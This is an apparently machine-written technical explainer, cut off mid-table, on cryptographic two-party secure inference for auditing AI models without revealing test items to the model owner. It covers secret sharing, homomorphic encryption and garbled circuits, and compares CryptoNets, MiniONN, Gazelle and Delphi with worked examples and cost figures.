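# Two-party secure inference for AI audits that hide the test data from the model owner

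## The audit problem and the cryptography it needs

Two-party secure inference is a set of cryptographic methods that let two parties run a machine-learning model together while one keeps the model secret and the other keeps the input secret. If the protocol is sound, they learn only the output they agreed in advance to reveal. Most of the research is aimed at medical or commercial privacy. For example, a hospital may want a diagnosis from another organisation's model without uploading its patients' records. The same methods apply to testing AI models, where the test and the model may both be secret.

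The auditor holds the secret test items, which are questions or records with their correct answers, and wants the model's score on them. The model owner holds the weights, the numbers set during training that determine the model's behaviour. Papers on secure inference protocols usually call the auditor the client and the owner the server.

### The dilemma

An auditor usually tests a company's model by sending questions through the company's API, the interface outside programs use to access the model. The owner therefore receives every question in plain text. It can promise not to keep them, and Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) accept in *Double Blind Evals* that no-logging rules and contracts have long kept outside test prompts confidential. But they object that the auditor has to trust the owner, and that even an owner who means to keep the promise may accidentally include test items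 in later training data.

Alternatively, the owner could give the auditor the weights to test on its own machines. Owners seldom agree to this, because the weights cost a great deal to develop and a leaked copy could be used to cause harm. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading company's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark, though some do get access to weights for other kinds of safety testing.

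*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey which found that 42 per cent of the papers it reviewed may have accidentally passed test data to the maker of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because the researchers used interfaces whose terms did not rule out training on user input. The survey put the total at 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks.

Rajore and colleagues sort solutions to the dilemma by whom the parties trust. The parties can trust the owner and use the API, or trust the auditor with the weights, which is natural only when the weights are already public. They can also give both secrets to a third party or to a secure enclave (a processor mode that encrypts data in use and shields it from the machine's operator). If they trust nobody, they can rely on cryptography.

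What they want to compute is the same in every case. Call the model's architecture M, its weights w, the test questions x₁, …, xₜ and the correct answers l₁, …, lₜ. Let zᵢ be 1 if M(w, xᵢ) = lᵢ, and 0 otherwise. The accuracy is then

Acc = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₜ) / t.

The owner contributes w, and the auditor contributes the questions and answers. Both know M, because the cryptographic protocols need a public description of the computation.

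### What exposure does to a score

Hiding test items from the model owner is worthwhile only if exposure spoils the test. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch, with 34 million to 344 million parameters (weights). They mixed into the training text between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems with worked solutions. Within each model size, they kept the total amount of training text the same, so a higher score could not come from more training. With up to 10 copies, the models scored close to the uncontaminated baseline. At around 100 copies, which make up only about 2 per cent of the largest model's training text, scores jumped to the ceiling.

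The models had memorised the problems without learning the mathematics. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, scores fell back to the baseline at every level of contamination.

An auditor should not read too much into the exact thresholds, because the largest model is tiny by current standards and MATH is only one benchmark. Training on additional fresh text and sampling the answers with more randomness both weakened the effect. The copies also included the solutions, whereas a question sent through an API arrives without its answer, so a cheating owner would have to work out the answers first. One stray copy did not visibly raise the score, but an owner who deliberately trains on the items has no reason to stop at one. In almost all the models, even a single copy pushed the loss on the test set (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text) below the lowest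 value the researchers estimated unlimited training on clean data could reach.

### The trusted referee

Cryptographers define the security of a joint computation by comparing it with an imaginary one run by a referee whom both sides trust completely. The owner gives the referee the weights, the auditor gives the referee the test items, and the referee runs the test in private and returns only the agreed output. Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek (2018) call this the ideal world in *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation*. In the real world, the parties exchange messages instead. The protocol is secure if an attacker can achieve nothing in the real world that it could not achieve in the ideal one. This definition replaces an older habit of listing forbidden leaks one by one, when nobody could be sure that the list was complete.

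A security proof starts from the auditor's "view", which consists of its input, its random choices and every message it receives. The cryptographer writes a program, called the simulator, that must produce a fake view from only the auditor's input and the final output. If no feasible computation can tell the fake view from a real one, the auditor learned nothing from the messages that it could not have worked out from its input and the output. A second simulator does the same for the owner's view.

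The definition doesn't protect anything that can be inferred from the output, because the referee returns the output. If the parties agree that the auditor will see the model's answer to every question, even a perfectly secure protocol delivers those answers, and an auditor who asks enough well-chosen questions may be able to use them to build an imitation of the model.

The referee also doesn't check where an input came from. An owner may enter a more cautious model than the one its customers use, and the protocol will then correctly compute the score for the wrong model while keeping the inputs secret. The security definition allows this because, as Evans and colleagues explain, a dishonest party has no well-defined "true" input to hold it to. The proof therefore lets the simulator choose whatever input explains the party's behaviour.

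In *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) examined 62 private inference systems for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. They note that "model privacy" in this literature means privacy of the weights. The model's architecture, matrix dimensions and input length usually remain visible.

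### Semi-honest and malicious parties

A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees. A malicious party may send any messages, including false ones. Evans and colleagues defend the semi-honest model, though they concede that it can seem weak at first because merely reading one's own messages hardly seems an attack. They argue that semi-honest protocols often serve as the basis for stronger ones, and that the model fits a party who acts honestly but cannot guarantee that nobody will later break into its storage. Accidental contamination is a similar case, in which the owner runs the audit faithfully and keeps the logs, and a year later somebody adds them to a training set. The semi-honest assumption looks doubtful for an owner who expects to lose customers over a bad score.

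Protection against malicious parties has considerably higher overhead, and few systems for transformers offer it. Of the 62 that Das and colleagues examined, 55 assume semi-honest parties, 4 allow for malicious ones, and 3 have an unclear assumption.

Even with full malicious security, a cheating party can usually stop the other from getting its output, although it cannot make the other accept a false one. Cryptographers call this guarantee "security with abort". The weakness arises because one party learns the result first and can then refuse to send the last message. A model owner who saw the score first could therefore break off an audit that had gone badly. To prevent this, the parties could let only the auditor receive the score, or they could agree to count an aborted run as a failure.

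### Fixed-point numbers and secret shares

Neural networks compute with fractions, while most of the protocols compute with whole numbers that wrap around at a limit, as the hours do on a clock. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Nimbus*, give the usual conversion: multiply the fraction x by a power of two, drop what remains after the point, and keep the remainder on division by a larger power of two,

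x̃ = ⌊x · 2^s⌋ mod 2^ℓ.

With s = 12, for instance, 0.375 becomes 1,536. The upper half of the range represents negative numbers. This encoding introduces a small rounding error. The product of two such numbers also has twice as many fractional digits as either factor, so the parties have to remove the extra digits after a multiplication, which requires a small separate protocol when the numbers are hidden.

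The simplest way to hide such a number is to split it into two secret shares, random-looking numbers that add up to it. Suppose both parties use arithmetic modulo 100, so that 99 + 1 = 0, and the auditor wants to share the value 37. It draws a random number, say 82, sends it to the owner, and keeps 37 − 82 = −45, which is 55 modulo 100. The owner learns nothing about 37, because the auditor drew 82 without regard to it. The owner shares its own value, 25, in the same way. It draws 60, sends that to the auditor, and keeps 65. To add the two hidden values, each party adds the two shares it holds.

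| | Auditor's share | Owner's share | Hidden value (mod 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor's value | 55 | 82 | 37 |
| Owner's value | 60 | 65 | 25 |
| Sum | 15 | 47 | 62 |

The parties exchanged no messages for the addition, and neither knows the result until they combine 15 and 47. Multiplying by a number that both know is just as easy. To triple the hidden 37 modulo 100, the auditor computes 3 × 55 = 65 and the owner computes 3 × 82 = 46. The new shares add up to 11, which equals 3 × 37 modulo 100.

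Multiplying two hidden values is harder. The product here is (55 + 82) × (60 + 65). The auditor can compute 55 × 60 alone and the owner can compute 82 × 65 alone, but the mixed terms 55 × 65 and 82 × 60 both require a number from each party, so the parties need further tools to compute them.

### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a party do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without the key. In an additive scheme, the party can add two encrypted numbers or multiply an encrypted number by one it knows. This is enough to compute a mixed term. The auditor encrypts 55 and sends it to the owner, who multiplies it by 65 without decrypting it.

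The schemes in common use hide each number under a little random noise. The noise grows with every operation, especially when two encrypted numbers are multiplied, and decryption fails if it grows too large. A levelled scheme therefore allows only a fixed number of successive multiplications, which the user chooses at the start. A fully homomorphic scheme removes this limit by bootstrapping, a slow step that reduces the noise in an encrypted number so the computation can continue. CKKS, a scheme from 2017, treats the noise as rounding error. It computes with approximate real numbers, which suits neural networks because their arithmetic is already approximate.

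Homomorphic encryption requires a lot of computation because encrypted numbers are much larger than plain ones and each operation on them is slow. Several schemes reduce this work by packing many values into one ciphertext and processing them together. The parties hardly need to communicate, so a slow connection does little harm.

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *BumbleBee* that the noise in a returned ciphertext also carries information about the computation that produced it, and that the key holder can read this noise. If the auditor holds the key, the noise can leak information about the owner's weights, which were used in the computation. The owner therefore has to mask the noise before returning the ciphertext, for example by adding much more noise.

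### Oblivious transfer and garbled circuits

In an oblivious transfer, a sender offers two messages and a receiver obtains one of them. The sender does not learn which one the receiver took, and the receiver learns nothing about the other. The two parties can use this to produce shares of a product. Suppose the sender holds 37 and the receiver holds a secret bit, 0 or 1. The sender draws a random number, say 20, and offers the messages 20 and 57. It keeps −20, which is 80 modulo 100, as its share. If the bit is 0, the receiver takes 20, and the shares 80 and 20 add up to 0 modulo 100. If the bit is 1, the receiver takes 57, and the shares 80 and 57 add up to 37. The parties can multiply whole numbers in the same way, by repeating this for each bit.

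Each oblivious transfer takes little computation, but a model needs a vast number of them. According to Lu and colleagues, using oblivious transfer for large matrix multiplications saves computing time but requires an enormous amount of network traffic, while homomorphic encryption reduces traffic but takes more computing time.

A garbled circuit, an idea that dates to Andrew Yao in the 1980s, handles a whole function at once. The parties first write the function as a circuit of logic gates. One party, the garbler, picks two random labels for every wire, one meaning 0 and one meaning 1. For each gate, it encrypts the correct output label under each of the four possible pairs of input labels and shuffles the results. The other party, the evaluator, gets the labels for its own input bits by oblivious transfer and the labels for the garbler's bits directly. With one label per input wire, it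 can decrypt exactly one of the four entries at each gate. It evaluates the circuit gate by gate without knowing whether any intermediate label means 0 or 1.

Garbled circuits need few message rounds however deep the circuit is, but their traffic grows with the number of gates. Comparing two 32-bit numbers takes a few dozen of the gates that add most to the traffic, while multiplying them takes hundreds or thousands. Garbled circuits are therefore reasonable for comparing numbers but poor for multiplying matrices.

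### Preprocessing

Much of this work does not depend on the test item, and the parties can do it beforehand. The standard example is the Beaver triple: random numbers a, b and c with c = a × b, of which each party holds shares. To multiply the hidden values x and y later, the parties reveal the differences x − a and y − b to each other. As a and b are random, the differences give nothing away. The product is

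xy = (x − a)(y − b) + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + c,

and each party can compute its share of the right-hand side alone, because both now know the differences and hold shares of a, b and c. What remains for the online phase is one short exchange.

The two parties can make the triples themselves, for example by oblivious transfer, as in *SecMoE* (2026), a protocol for a family of language models. Or they can rely on a dealer, a third party who makes and distributes the triples without ever seeing the model or the test items. Using a dealer saves a great deal of work, but the parties must trust the dealer not to collude with either side, since that could expose the other side's secrets.

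Random material of this kind can be used only once because reuse reveals how the hidden values differ, as *FuseFSS* (2026), which assumes a dealer, explains. If the parties hide 37 and 25 by adding the same random number, 14, they reveal 51 and 39, whose difference, 12, is also the difference between the secrets. An audit of a thousand items therefore needs a thousand sets of material, and a published running time that covers only the online phase leaves out the time spent preparing them. Some preparation can be reused. In *Nimbus*, Li and colleagues have the owner send its encrypted weights to the other party once, for use with every later query.

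### Why linear layers are cheap and nonlinear layers dear

A neural network alternates between linear layers, which multiply inputs by weights and add up the results, and nonlinear operations. Among the nonlinear operations, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, GELU is a smoother version of ReLU, and softmax turns a list of scores into proportions by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. On an ordinary computer, the linear layers take most of the time. Under cryptography, the nonlinear operations take most of the time, according to Das and colleagues.

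Linear layers consist of additions and multiplications, which shares and homomorphic encryption both support. With preprocessing, a linear layer on shares takes one round of messages, and under homomorphic encryption it uses little of the allowance for successive multiplications. ReLU depends on whether a number is negative, which neither party can tell from its own share. For example, suppose the shares are added modulo 100, and 50 to 99 stand for the negative numbers. If the auditor's share is 55 and the owner's is 82, the hidden value is 37. If the owner's share is 42 instead, the hidden value is 97, which stands for −3. The auditor holds 55 in both cases. To find the sign, the parties have to run a joint protocol over the digits of both shares, with several rounds of messages, and they have to do something similar for every value in the layer. Lu and colleagues count about 3.9 million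 evaluations of GELU in one run of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

Homomorphic encryption avoids the rounds of communication but does not directly support comparison, exponentials or division. It has to approximate them with polynomials, and a more accurate polynomial generally needs more successive multiplications. *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collects figures from two 2022 systems. Nonlinear operations took over 85 per cent of a run of more than 50 seconds in the system built on secret shares, and around 60 per cent of a run of more than 280 seconds in the one that used homomorphic encryption.

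When the parties work with shares, the traffic for linear layers still grows with the size of the model, and multiplying by weights that are themselves in shares takes more work than multiplying by weights that one party knows. The most demanding nonlinear operation depends on the approach. GELU requires heavy traffic with shares, but a short polynomial is enough under encryption. Layer normalisation, which rescales the values between layers, requires an inverse square root, and this uses the most successive multiplications under encryption. To use each approach where it works better, hybrid systems such as *CryptoGen* (2026) run the linear layers under homomorphic encryption, convert the encrypted results into shares, and handle the nonlinear operations with share-based protocols.

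The other common way to reduce computation is to change the function. One system replaces GELU with 0.125x² + 0.25x + 0.5, which is much easier to compute on hidden numbers but differs enough from the original that the model needs retraining. This may be acceptable to a hospital that wants a usable diagnosis, but it is awkward for an audit, because the score describes the altered model while the owner's customers use the original. Das and colleagues class only 7 of their 62 systems as exact; 40 approximate some of the operations and 14 modify the model. The discrepancy can be slight, and Li and colleagues report an average accuracy loss of 0.08 per cent with the polynomials in *Nimbus*. But an auditor who tests a retrained substitute would have to establish separately that it behaves like the model on sale.

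## CryptoNets and MiniONN: the first neural networks run on hidden inputs

An early scheme for running a neural network on hidden inputs, from 2006, had the model owner multiply the encrypted inputs by its weights and send the results back to the party with the data. That party decrypted them, computed the nonlinear function, and encrypted the outcome for the next layer. An auditor using this scheme would see intermediate values at every layer. Liu, Juuti and colleagues report in *Oblivious Neural Network Predictions via MiniONN transformations* that these values reveal significant information about the model. CryptoNets, from 2016, and their own system, MiniONN, from 2017, closed this leak in different ways. Faster protocols have since replaced both, but designers still choose between the same two approaches or combine them.

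*CryptoNets* (Gilad-Bachrach, Dowlin and colleagues, 2016) relies on homomorphic encryption alone. The data holder encrypts its images and sends them to the model owner, who runs the whole network on the ciphertexts and returns encrypted outputs that only the data holder can decrypt. In an audit, the owner would learn neither the test images nor the model's answers, and the auditor would score the answers itself.

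### Replacing ReLU with a square

Since homomorphic encryption cannot compute ReLU directly, Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues replaced it with x², which takes a single multiplication. They also replaced max pooling with average pooling, which takes the average of each small patch of an image instead of its largest value.

CryptoNets was tested on MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, 10,000 of which are for testing. *Low Latency Privacy Preserving Inference* (Brutzkus, Elisha and Gilad-Bachrach, 2018) describes the small network. A linear layer turns each image's 784 pixels into 845 values, which the network squares. A second linear layer reduces these to 100 values, which the network also squares, and a last layer gives a score for each of the ten digits. The network reads about 99 per cent of the test images correctly.

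Squaring does not approximate ReLU. ReLU turns −3 into 0 and leaves 3 unchanged, while squaring turns both into 9. An owner therefore has to train a new model that uses squaring, rather than replace ReLU in one that is already trained.

Each layer of squares also doubles the degree of the polynomial the network computes. Two layers produce polynomials of degree 4 in the pixels, and ten would produce degree 1,024. More successive multiplications require larger ciphertexts, which slow down every operation. The numbers also grow, because CryptoNets computes with exact whole numbers and does not round them between layers. A value of 1,000 becomes a million after one squaring and a 1 followed by 96 zeros after five. Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues split large numbers into several smaller ones and ran the network on each part, but the work grows with the number of parts. Brutzkus and colleagues considered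 even AlexNet, an image network from 2012, out of reach for this approach.

A reviewer for ICML, the conference that published CryptoNets, doubted that the result showed much about deep learning. The reviewer argued that people use deep networks because they capture relationships that low-degree polynomials miss, and that older methods that didn't use them had already reached 99 per cent accuracy on MNIST. Success on ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs to classify, would have impressed the reviewer.

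Later researchers have partly answered this objection. Al Hossain and Rahman (2025), in *A Training Framework for Optimal and Stable Training of Polynomial Neural Networks*, trained an 18-layer image network with polynomials of degree 2. It scored 89 per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, against 91 per cent for the same kind of network with ReLU. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the scores were 63 and 64 per cent. Such networks are hard to train because a polynomial resembles ReLU only within the range where the researchers fitted it. Outside that range, the term with the highest power dominates, and the values can grow rapidly from layer to layer. Al Hossain and Rahman added a training penalty that rises exponentially when values leave the range, and they limited the size of the training updates. Researchers are still studying how to choose the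 degree. *AutoPoly-HE* (2026) describes an automated method that trains a network at each degree and weighs its accuracy against the number of successive multiplications.

Similar average scores are not enough for an auditor, because two models that score 89 and 91 per cent may still disagree on many individual images and fail more often on different groups of people.

The alternative is to leave the weights alone and approximate the original function more closely. For a function f, the designer chooses a range [a, b] and a permitted error τ, then looks for the polynomial p of lowest degree such that

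|f(x) − p(x)| ≤ τ for every x between a and b.

A wider range or a smaller error generally requires a higher-degree polynomial. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for a language model. It estimates the ranges from sample text and adds safety margins because later inputs may fall outside the sampled ranges. Audit inputs may exceed the estimated ranges more often than ordinary inputs do, since auditors often choose unusual inputs on purpose.

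Some encryption schemes work on single bits and can compute ReLU exactly, but they are slow. *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (Njungle, Jahns and Kinsy, 2026) cites 2,256 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for the best such system, on a network of only a few layers.

### Packing thousands of images together

Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues packed the images into one ciphertext per pixel position. The first ciphertext holds the first pixel of every image in the batch, the second holds the second pixel, and so on up to the 784th. When the owner multiplies the first ciphertext by a weight, this multiplies the first pixel of every image at once.

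The February 2016 version of *CryptoNets* processed a batch of 8,192 images in 570 seconds, or about 51,700 predictions an hour. The conference version reached about 59,000 an hour on a single PC. A batch of one image takes as long as a full batch, because the model owner performs the same operations on the same number of ciphertexts. Brutzkus and colleagues ran the original program on their own machine and reported 205 seconds for one prediction.

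A second ICML reviewer complained that the paper called this throughput high without giving a figure for the unencrypted network, which would be many orders of magnitude faster. The criticism is fair, but the rate was good for encrypted computation. An auditor can benefit from it because it has all its test items at the start and only needs the score at the end, whereas a patient waiting for a diagnosis has one image and wants the answer soon.

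Brutzkus and colleagues later packed a whole image into a few ciphertexts and rearranged the values between layers, which brought the time for one MNIST prediction down to 2.2 seconds. A faster encryption library sped up prediction about 8 times, and the new packing sped it up about a further 11 times. At 2.2 seconds each, the 10,000 MNIST test images would take just over six hours one after another. At the rate of the original CryptoNets, they would take about ten minutes, or somewhat longer if the last batch was partly empty. CryptoNets would therefore be about 36 times faster for the audit, despite being 93 times slower for one image, though the two rates come from different machines.

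However, batches need a lot of memory because each value in the network has its own ciphertext. For a CIFAR-10 network whose first hidden layer has 16,268 values, Brutzkus and colleagues estimate that the CryptoNets packing would take hundreds of gigabytes. Their own packing needed 12 gigabytes and took about 12 minutes for one image.

Memory and time are still obstacles in 2026. Njungle and colleagues run 512 CIFAR-10 images together through ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network modified for encryption. This takes 8.86 seconds per image and 99 gigabytes of memory, while the previous best batched system took 15.76 seconds per image and 370 gigabytes. The fastest result they list for a single image is 255 seconds. At these rates, the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about 25 hours in batches and nearly 30 days one at a time. They consider batched inference much less mature than inference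 on single inputs.

The 2016 program itself would no longer be a sound choice, because cryptographers later found weaknesses in its encryption scheme. Brutzkus and colleagues used a different scheme.

### How MiniONN converts a trained network

Liu and colleagues designed MiniONN to run existing networks without retraining them. The two parties hold secret shares of the values at every layer. They prepare for the linear layers in advance and use garbled circuits for ReLU.

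Suppose the owner's weight is 3, the auditor's pixel is 12, and both compute modulo 100. In the preprocessing phase, the auditor draws a random number, say 82. The parties then use homomorphic encryption to obtain random shares of 3 × 82, which is 46 modulo 100. The owner might get 71 and the auditor 75. In the online phase, the auditor sends 12 − 82, which is 30 modulo 100. The owner computes 3 × 30 + 71, which is 61 modulo 100, and the auditor keeps its 75. The two shares add up to 36 modulo 100, which is 3 × 12.

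A whole row of weights w works in the same way. Before the audit, the auditor draws a list of random numbers r, and the parties obtain shares u and v such that

u + v = w · r,

where the dot stands for multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Later the auditor sends x − r in place of its input x. The owner computes w · (x − r) + b + u, where b is a constant that belongs to the layer. The auditor's share is v, and the sum of the two is w · x + b, as the network requires.

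To make these shares, the owner encrypts its weights and sends them to the auditor. The auditor multiplies them by r, subtracts random numbers that become its own share, and returns the result for the owner to decrypt. The owner has to send the encrypted weights only once, but the auditor needs a fresh r for every test item.

To compute ReLU, the parties run a garbled circuit that adds their shares and replaces a negative sum with zero. The circuit gives the owner the result minus another random number, which the auditor has already used to prepare the next linear layer, so the parties can start that layer immediately. Garbled circuits also remove the surplus digits after multiplications and compute max pooling, so the owner doesn't have to change the network to suit the cryptography.

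MiniONN computes ReLU and squares exactly but approximates the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function, with line segments. Liu and colleagues tested this approximation on a small language model trained to predict the next word. With more than 12 segments, the model's loss was 4.76, compared with 4.74 using the true sigmoid (lower is better).

Mohassel and Zhang built *SecureML*, another system from 2017, mainly to train models on data split between two servers that do not collude. They found that a polynomial replacing the sigmoid needed a degree of at least 10 to come close to the original accuracy, so they designed a new function out of two ReLUs and trained their models with it. The function worked well in their models, but when Liu and colleagues tried it in their language model, the loss diverged to infinity.

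### Time and traffic in MiniONN

Liu and colleagues ran MiniONN on two ordinary desktop computers. The table gives their results for one image, with the preprocessing phase before the plus sign and the online phase after.

| Network and test set | Activation | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Traffic (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureML's network, MNIST | Square | 97.6% | 0.9 + 0.14 | 3.8 + 12 |
| CryptoNets' network, MNIST | Square | 98.95% | 0.88 + 0.4 | 3.6 + 44 |
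| Larger network, MNIST | ReLU | 99.31% | 3.58 + 5.74 | 20.9 + 636.6 |
| Larger network, CIFAR-10 | ReLU | 81.61% | 472 + 72 | 3,046 + 6,226 |

Mohassel and Zhang had reported 4.7 seconds of preprocessing and 0.18 seconds online for the first network. MiniONN's advantage is mostly in preprocessing, where packing many numbers into each ciphertext cut the encrypted multiplications for the first layer from 100,352 to 25. Different hardware may explain some of the gap, because Liu and colleagues compared their own measurements with published figures.

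For the second network, Liu and colleagues report 297.5 seconds and 372.2 MB for CryptoNets. MiniONN took 1.28 seconds in total, 230 times faster, with about an eighth of the traffic. This comparison is for a single image, however. Liu and colleagues concede that CryptoNets has six times MiniONN's throughput when one client sends a very large number of requests and can wait several minutes for the answers. Those conditions fit an audit well.

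The factor of six counts only MiniONN's online time of 0.4 seconds per image, or 9,000 images an hour. With preprocessing included, MiniONN processes about 2,800 images an hour one after another, and CryptoNets' throughput is about 18 times higher. CryptoNets sends more data than MiniONN for a single image, but far less for 10,000. It sends its 372.2 MB once per batch, so 10,000 images need around 1 GB, while MiniONN would send 476 GB at 47.6 MB per image.

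The networks with ReLU are far more demanding. The CIFAR-10 network has seven layers of ReLU, and a single image takes about nine minutes and 9.3 GB of traffic. At this rate, the full test set of 10,000 images would take 63 days and 93 terabytes. Liu and colleagues call this network too demanding. They suggest that a designer could shrink a network to save time. In their larger MNIST network, removing three quarters of the ReLUs cut the online time from 5.74 seconds to 1.51 and the accuracy from 99.31 to 98.42 per cent. An owner can shrink a model this way before putting it on sale, but if the owner shrinks it only for the audit, the auditor again scores a substitute instead of the model being sold.

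### One exchange or many

CryptoNets requires one message in each direction. The auditor can send its encrypted items, disconnect, and collect the encrypted answers later, while the owner does nearly all the computation. In MiniONN, both parties must stay connected and exchange messages at every nonlinear layer, so a deeper network means more waiting on a slow connection. Processing many items in parallel avoids repeating these waits for each one, but each item still needs its own randomness and garbled circuits.

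The approaches also differ in what they reveal about the model. MiniONN reveals the architecture to the auditor. Liu and colleagues defend this by arguing that companies and academics publish such details anyway, but this is less often true of commercial models today. They say CryptoNets hides everything about the model, though Brutzkus and colleagues cite an argument that the encryption settings can reveal some of the network's structure. Both systems show the auditor the model's answers, which can be used to copy the model. To slow down such copying, Liu and colleagues propose that the owner limit the number of requests. For an audit, the limit would have to be high enough to run a whole benchmark.

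For an audit, the main trade-off is between efficiency per item and fidelity to the model on sale. CryptoNets spreads its heavy computation over thousands of items, but the owner has to train a special model whose nonlinear operation is squaring. MiniONN runs the owner's own ReLU network, but every item takes more time and network traffic. Fan and colleagues (2026) describe the field in much the same terms, contrasting interactive protocols, which send large amounts of intermediate data over many rounds, with a single encrypted exchange. The encrypted approach now extends to Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) runs it on 128 encrypted tokens in 25.3 seconds with eight data-centre GPUs, still using polynomials for the nonlinear operations.

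## Gazelle, Delphi and Cheetah: faster protocols for image networks

MiniONN could run an owner's own ReLU network, but it needed about nine minutes and 9.3 GB of traffic to process one small CIFAR-10 photograph. Four protocols published between 2018 and 2022 reduced the time and traffic enough to run ResNet50, a 50-layer network that sorts full-sized photographs into a thousand classes, in a few minutes. Like MiniONN, they have the two parties share the hidden values between layers, and they use one cryptographic method for the linear layers and another for ReLU.

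A very small layer is enough to compare them. The owner's weights are (2, 1), the auditor's test item is (3, 5), and the correct output is 2 × 3 + 1 × 5 = 11. All arithmetic is modulo 100, with 50 to 99 representing −50 to −1.

### Gazelle: rotating encrypted numbers

*GAZELLE* (Juvekar, Vaikuntanathan and Chandrakasan, 2018) applies homomorphic encryption to the test item itself, whereas MiniONN uses it only to prepare random material. The auditor packs many values from one image into the slots of a ciphertext and sends it to the owner, who multiplies it by the weights. CryptoNets had instead filled each ciphertext with pixels from thousands of images.

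Gazelle packs the values that a linear layer has to add up into different slots of the same ciphertext, but encrypted addition only adds matching slots. The owner therefore rotates the ciphertext, which moves every value along by some number of slots. In the small layer, the auditor sends an encryption of (3, 5). The owner multiplies it slot by slot by (2, 1) to get (6, 5), rotates a copy to get (5, 6), and adds the two to get (11, 11). All of this happens under encryption, so the owner sees neither the auditor's values nor the results.

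Rotations are slow. On the machines Juvekar and colleagues used, adding two ciphertexts of 2,048 slots took 5 microseconds, multiplying one by known numbers took 10, and rotating one took 268. Much of their design aims to avoid rotations.

The obvious method computes each output separately. A layer with 1,024 inputs and 128 outputs needs ten rotations per output, or 1,280 in all, and the result is 128 ciphertexts with one useful number in each. An older method by Shai Halevi and Victor Shoup takes the weights along the diagonals of the matrix instead. Suppose the small layer has a second output with weights (4, 3), so the correct results are 11 and 27. The owner multiplies the encrypted (3, 5) by the first diagonal, (2, 3), and gets (6, 15). It then rotates the input to (5, 3), multiplies that by the other diagonal, (1, 4), and gets (5, 12). The sum is (11, 27). Both outputs are in one ciphertext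 after a single rotation, because numbers for the same output always land in the same slot.

Every rotation in the diagonal method starts from the same input ciphertext, so the owner can do the shared work once. This takes 231 microseconds, and each rotation then takes only 35. Juvekar and colleagues also combined the two methods for layers with fewer outputs than inputs. For the layer with 1,024 inputs and 128 outputs, the obvious method took 880 milliseconds, the diagonal method took 192, and the combination took 16, using 67 rotations.

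Convolutions use the same operations. A convolution slides a small filter of weights across the image. For a 3 × 3 filter, the owner makes eight rotated copies of the encrypted image, multiplies the original and each copy by the matching weight, using zeros where the filter would run over the edge, and adds the results.

The owner now holds an encryption of 11. To turn it into shares, the owner adds a random number, say 70, under encryption and sends the result to the auditor. The auditor decrypts it and gets 81 as its share, while the owner keeps −70, which is 30 modulo 100. The two shares add up to 111, which is 11 modulo 100. As in MiniONN, a garbled circuit then computes ReLU and produces new shares. For the next linear layer, the auditor encrypts its new share and sends it to the owner, who adds its own share under encryption.

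The auditor sends a fresh ciphertext at every layer, so noise doesn't build up from one layer to the next. Juvekar and colleagues call this bootstrapping by interaction. A deeper network needs more rounds of messages but not larger ciphertexts, which it would need in CryptoNets.

On the CIFAR-10 network that Liu and colleagues had used for MiniONN, Gazelle took 12.9 seconds and 1.24 GB of communication per image, including preprocessing. At that rate, the 10,000 test images would take about 36 hours and 12 terabytes, compared with 63 days and 93 terabytes for MiniONN.

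Juvekar and colleagues also report that Gazelle takes 0.03 seconds to process one MNIST image with the CryptoNets network. That is 120,000 images an hour, about twice the 59,000 that CryptoNets reached with full batches, so the interactive approach no longer had lower throughput on this network. However, the two systems ran on different machines, and Gazelle needed no garbled circuits here because this network uses squares instead of ReLU.

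Juvekar and colleagues mention that Gazelle could also batch images if the owner packed the same part of several images into one ciphertext. This would raise throughput but increase the delay for each image. They note that it would waste some slots and reveal the filter sizes, which the ordinary version hides. The ordinary version also hides which layers are convolutions, but it reveals the number of layers and the size of each unless the owner pads the network with dummy operations.

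They also discuss a case very close to an audit, in which a customer wants to test a model before buying it and the seller worries that the customer will use the answers to train an imitation. Like Liu and colleagues, they suggest limiting the number of queries. They argue that a small number of answers gives the customer little more than a small labelled dataset, which it could have obtained by asking an expert to label the images.

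### Delphi: doing the encrypted work in advance

In Gazelle, the owner can start the encrypted multiplications only when the item arrives, which becomes slow for deeper networks. According to slides for the conference talk on *DELPHI*, Gazelle needs about 82 seconds and 600 MB to process one image with ResNet-32, a 32-layer network for CIFAR-100.

Mishra, Lehmkuhl and colleagues (2020), in *Delphi*, moved the encryption into the preprocessing phase. Let W be the owner's weight matrix and x the auditor's item. Before the audit, the auditor draws a random mask r, encrypts it and sends it to the owner. The owner draws its own random mask s, computes Wr − s under encryption and returns the result, which the auditor decrypts and keeps as its share. When the item is known, the auditor sends x − r without encryption, and the owner computes its share, W(x − r) + s. The shares add up to the correct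 output:

(Wr − s) + (W(x − r) + s) = Wr − s + Wx − Wr + s = Wx.

In the small layer, suppose the auditor's mask is (40, 7) and the owner's mask is 30. The owner computes 2 × 40 + 1 × 7 − 30 = 57 under encryption, so the auditor's share is 57. Later the auditor subtracts its mask from the item and sends the owner the result, (3 − 40, 5 − 7) = (−37, −2), which is (63, 98) modulo 100. The owner computes 2 × 63 + 1 × 98 + 30 = 254, so its share is 54 modulo 100. The shares 57 and 54 add up to 111, which is 11 modulo 100.

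| Phase | Auditor knows | Owner knows |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | Its mask (40, 7) and its share, 57 | Weights (2, 1), its mask 30, and a ciphertext it cannot read |
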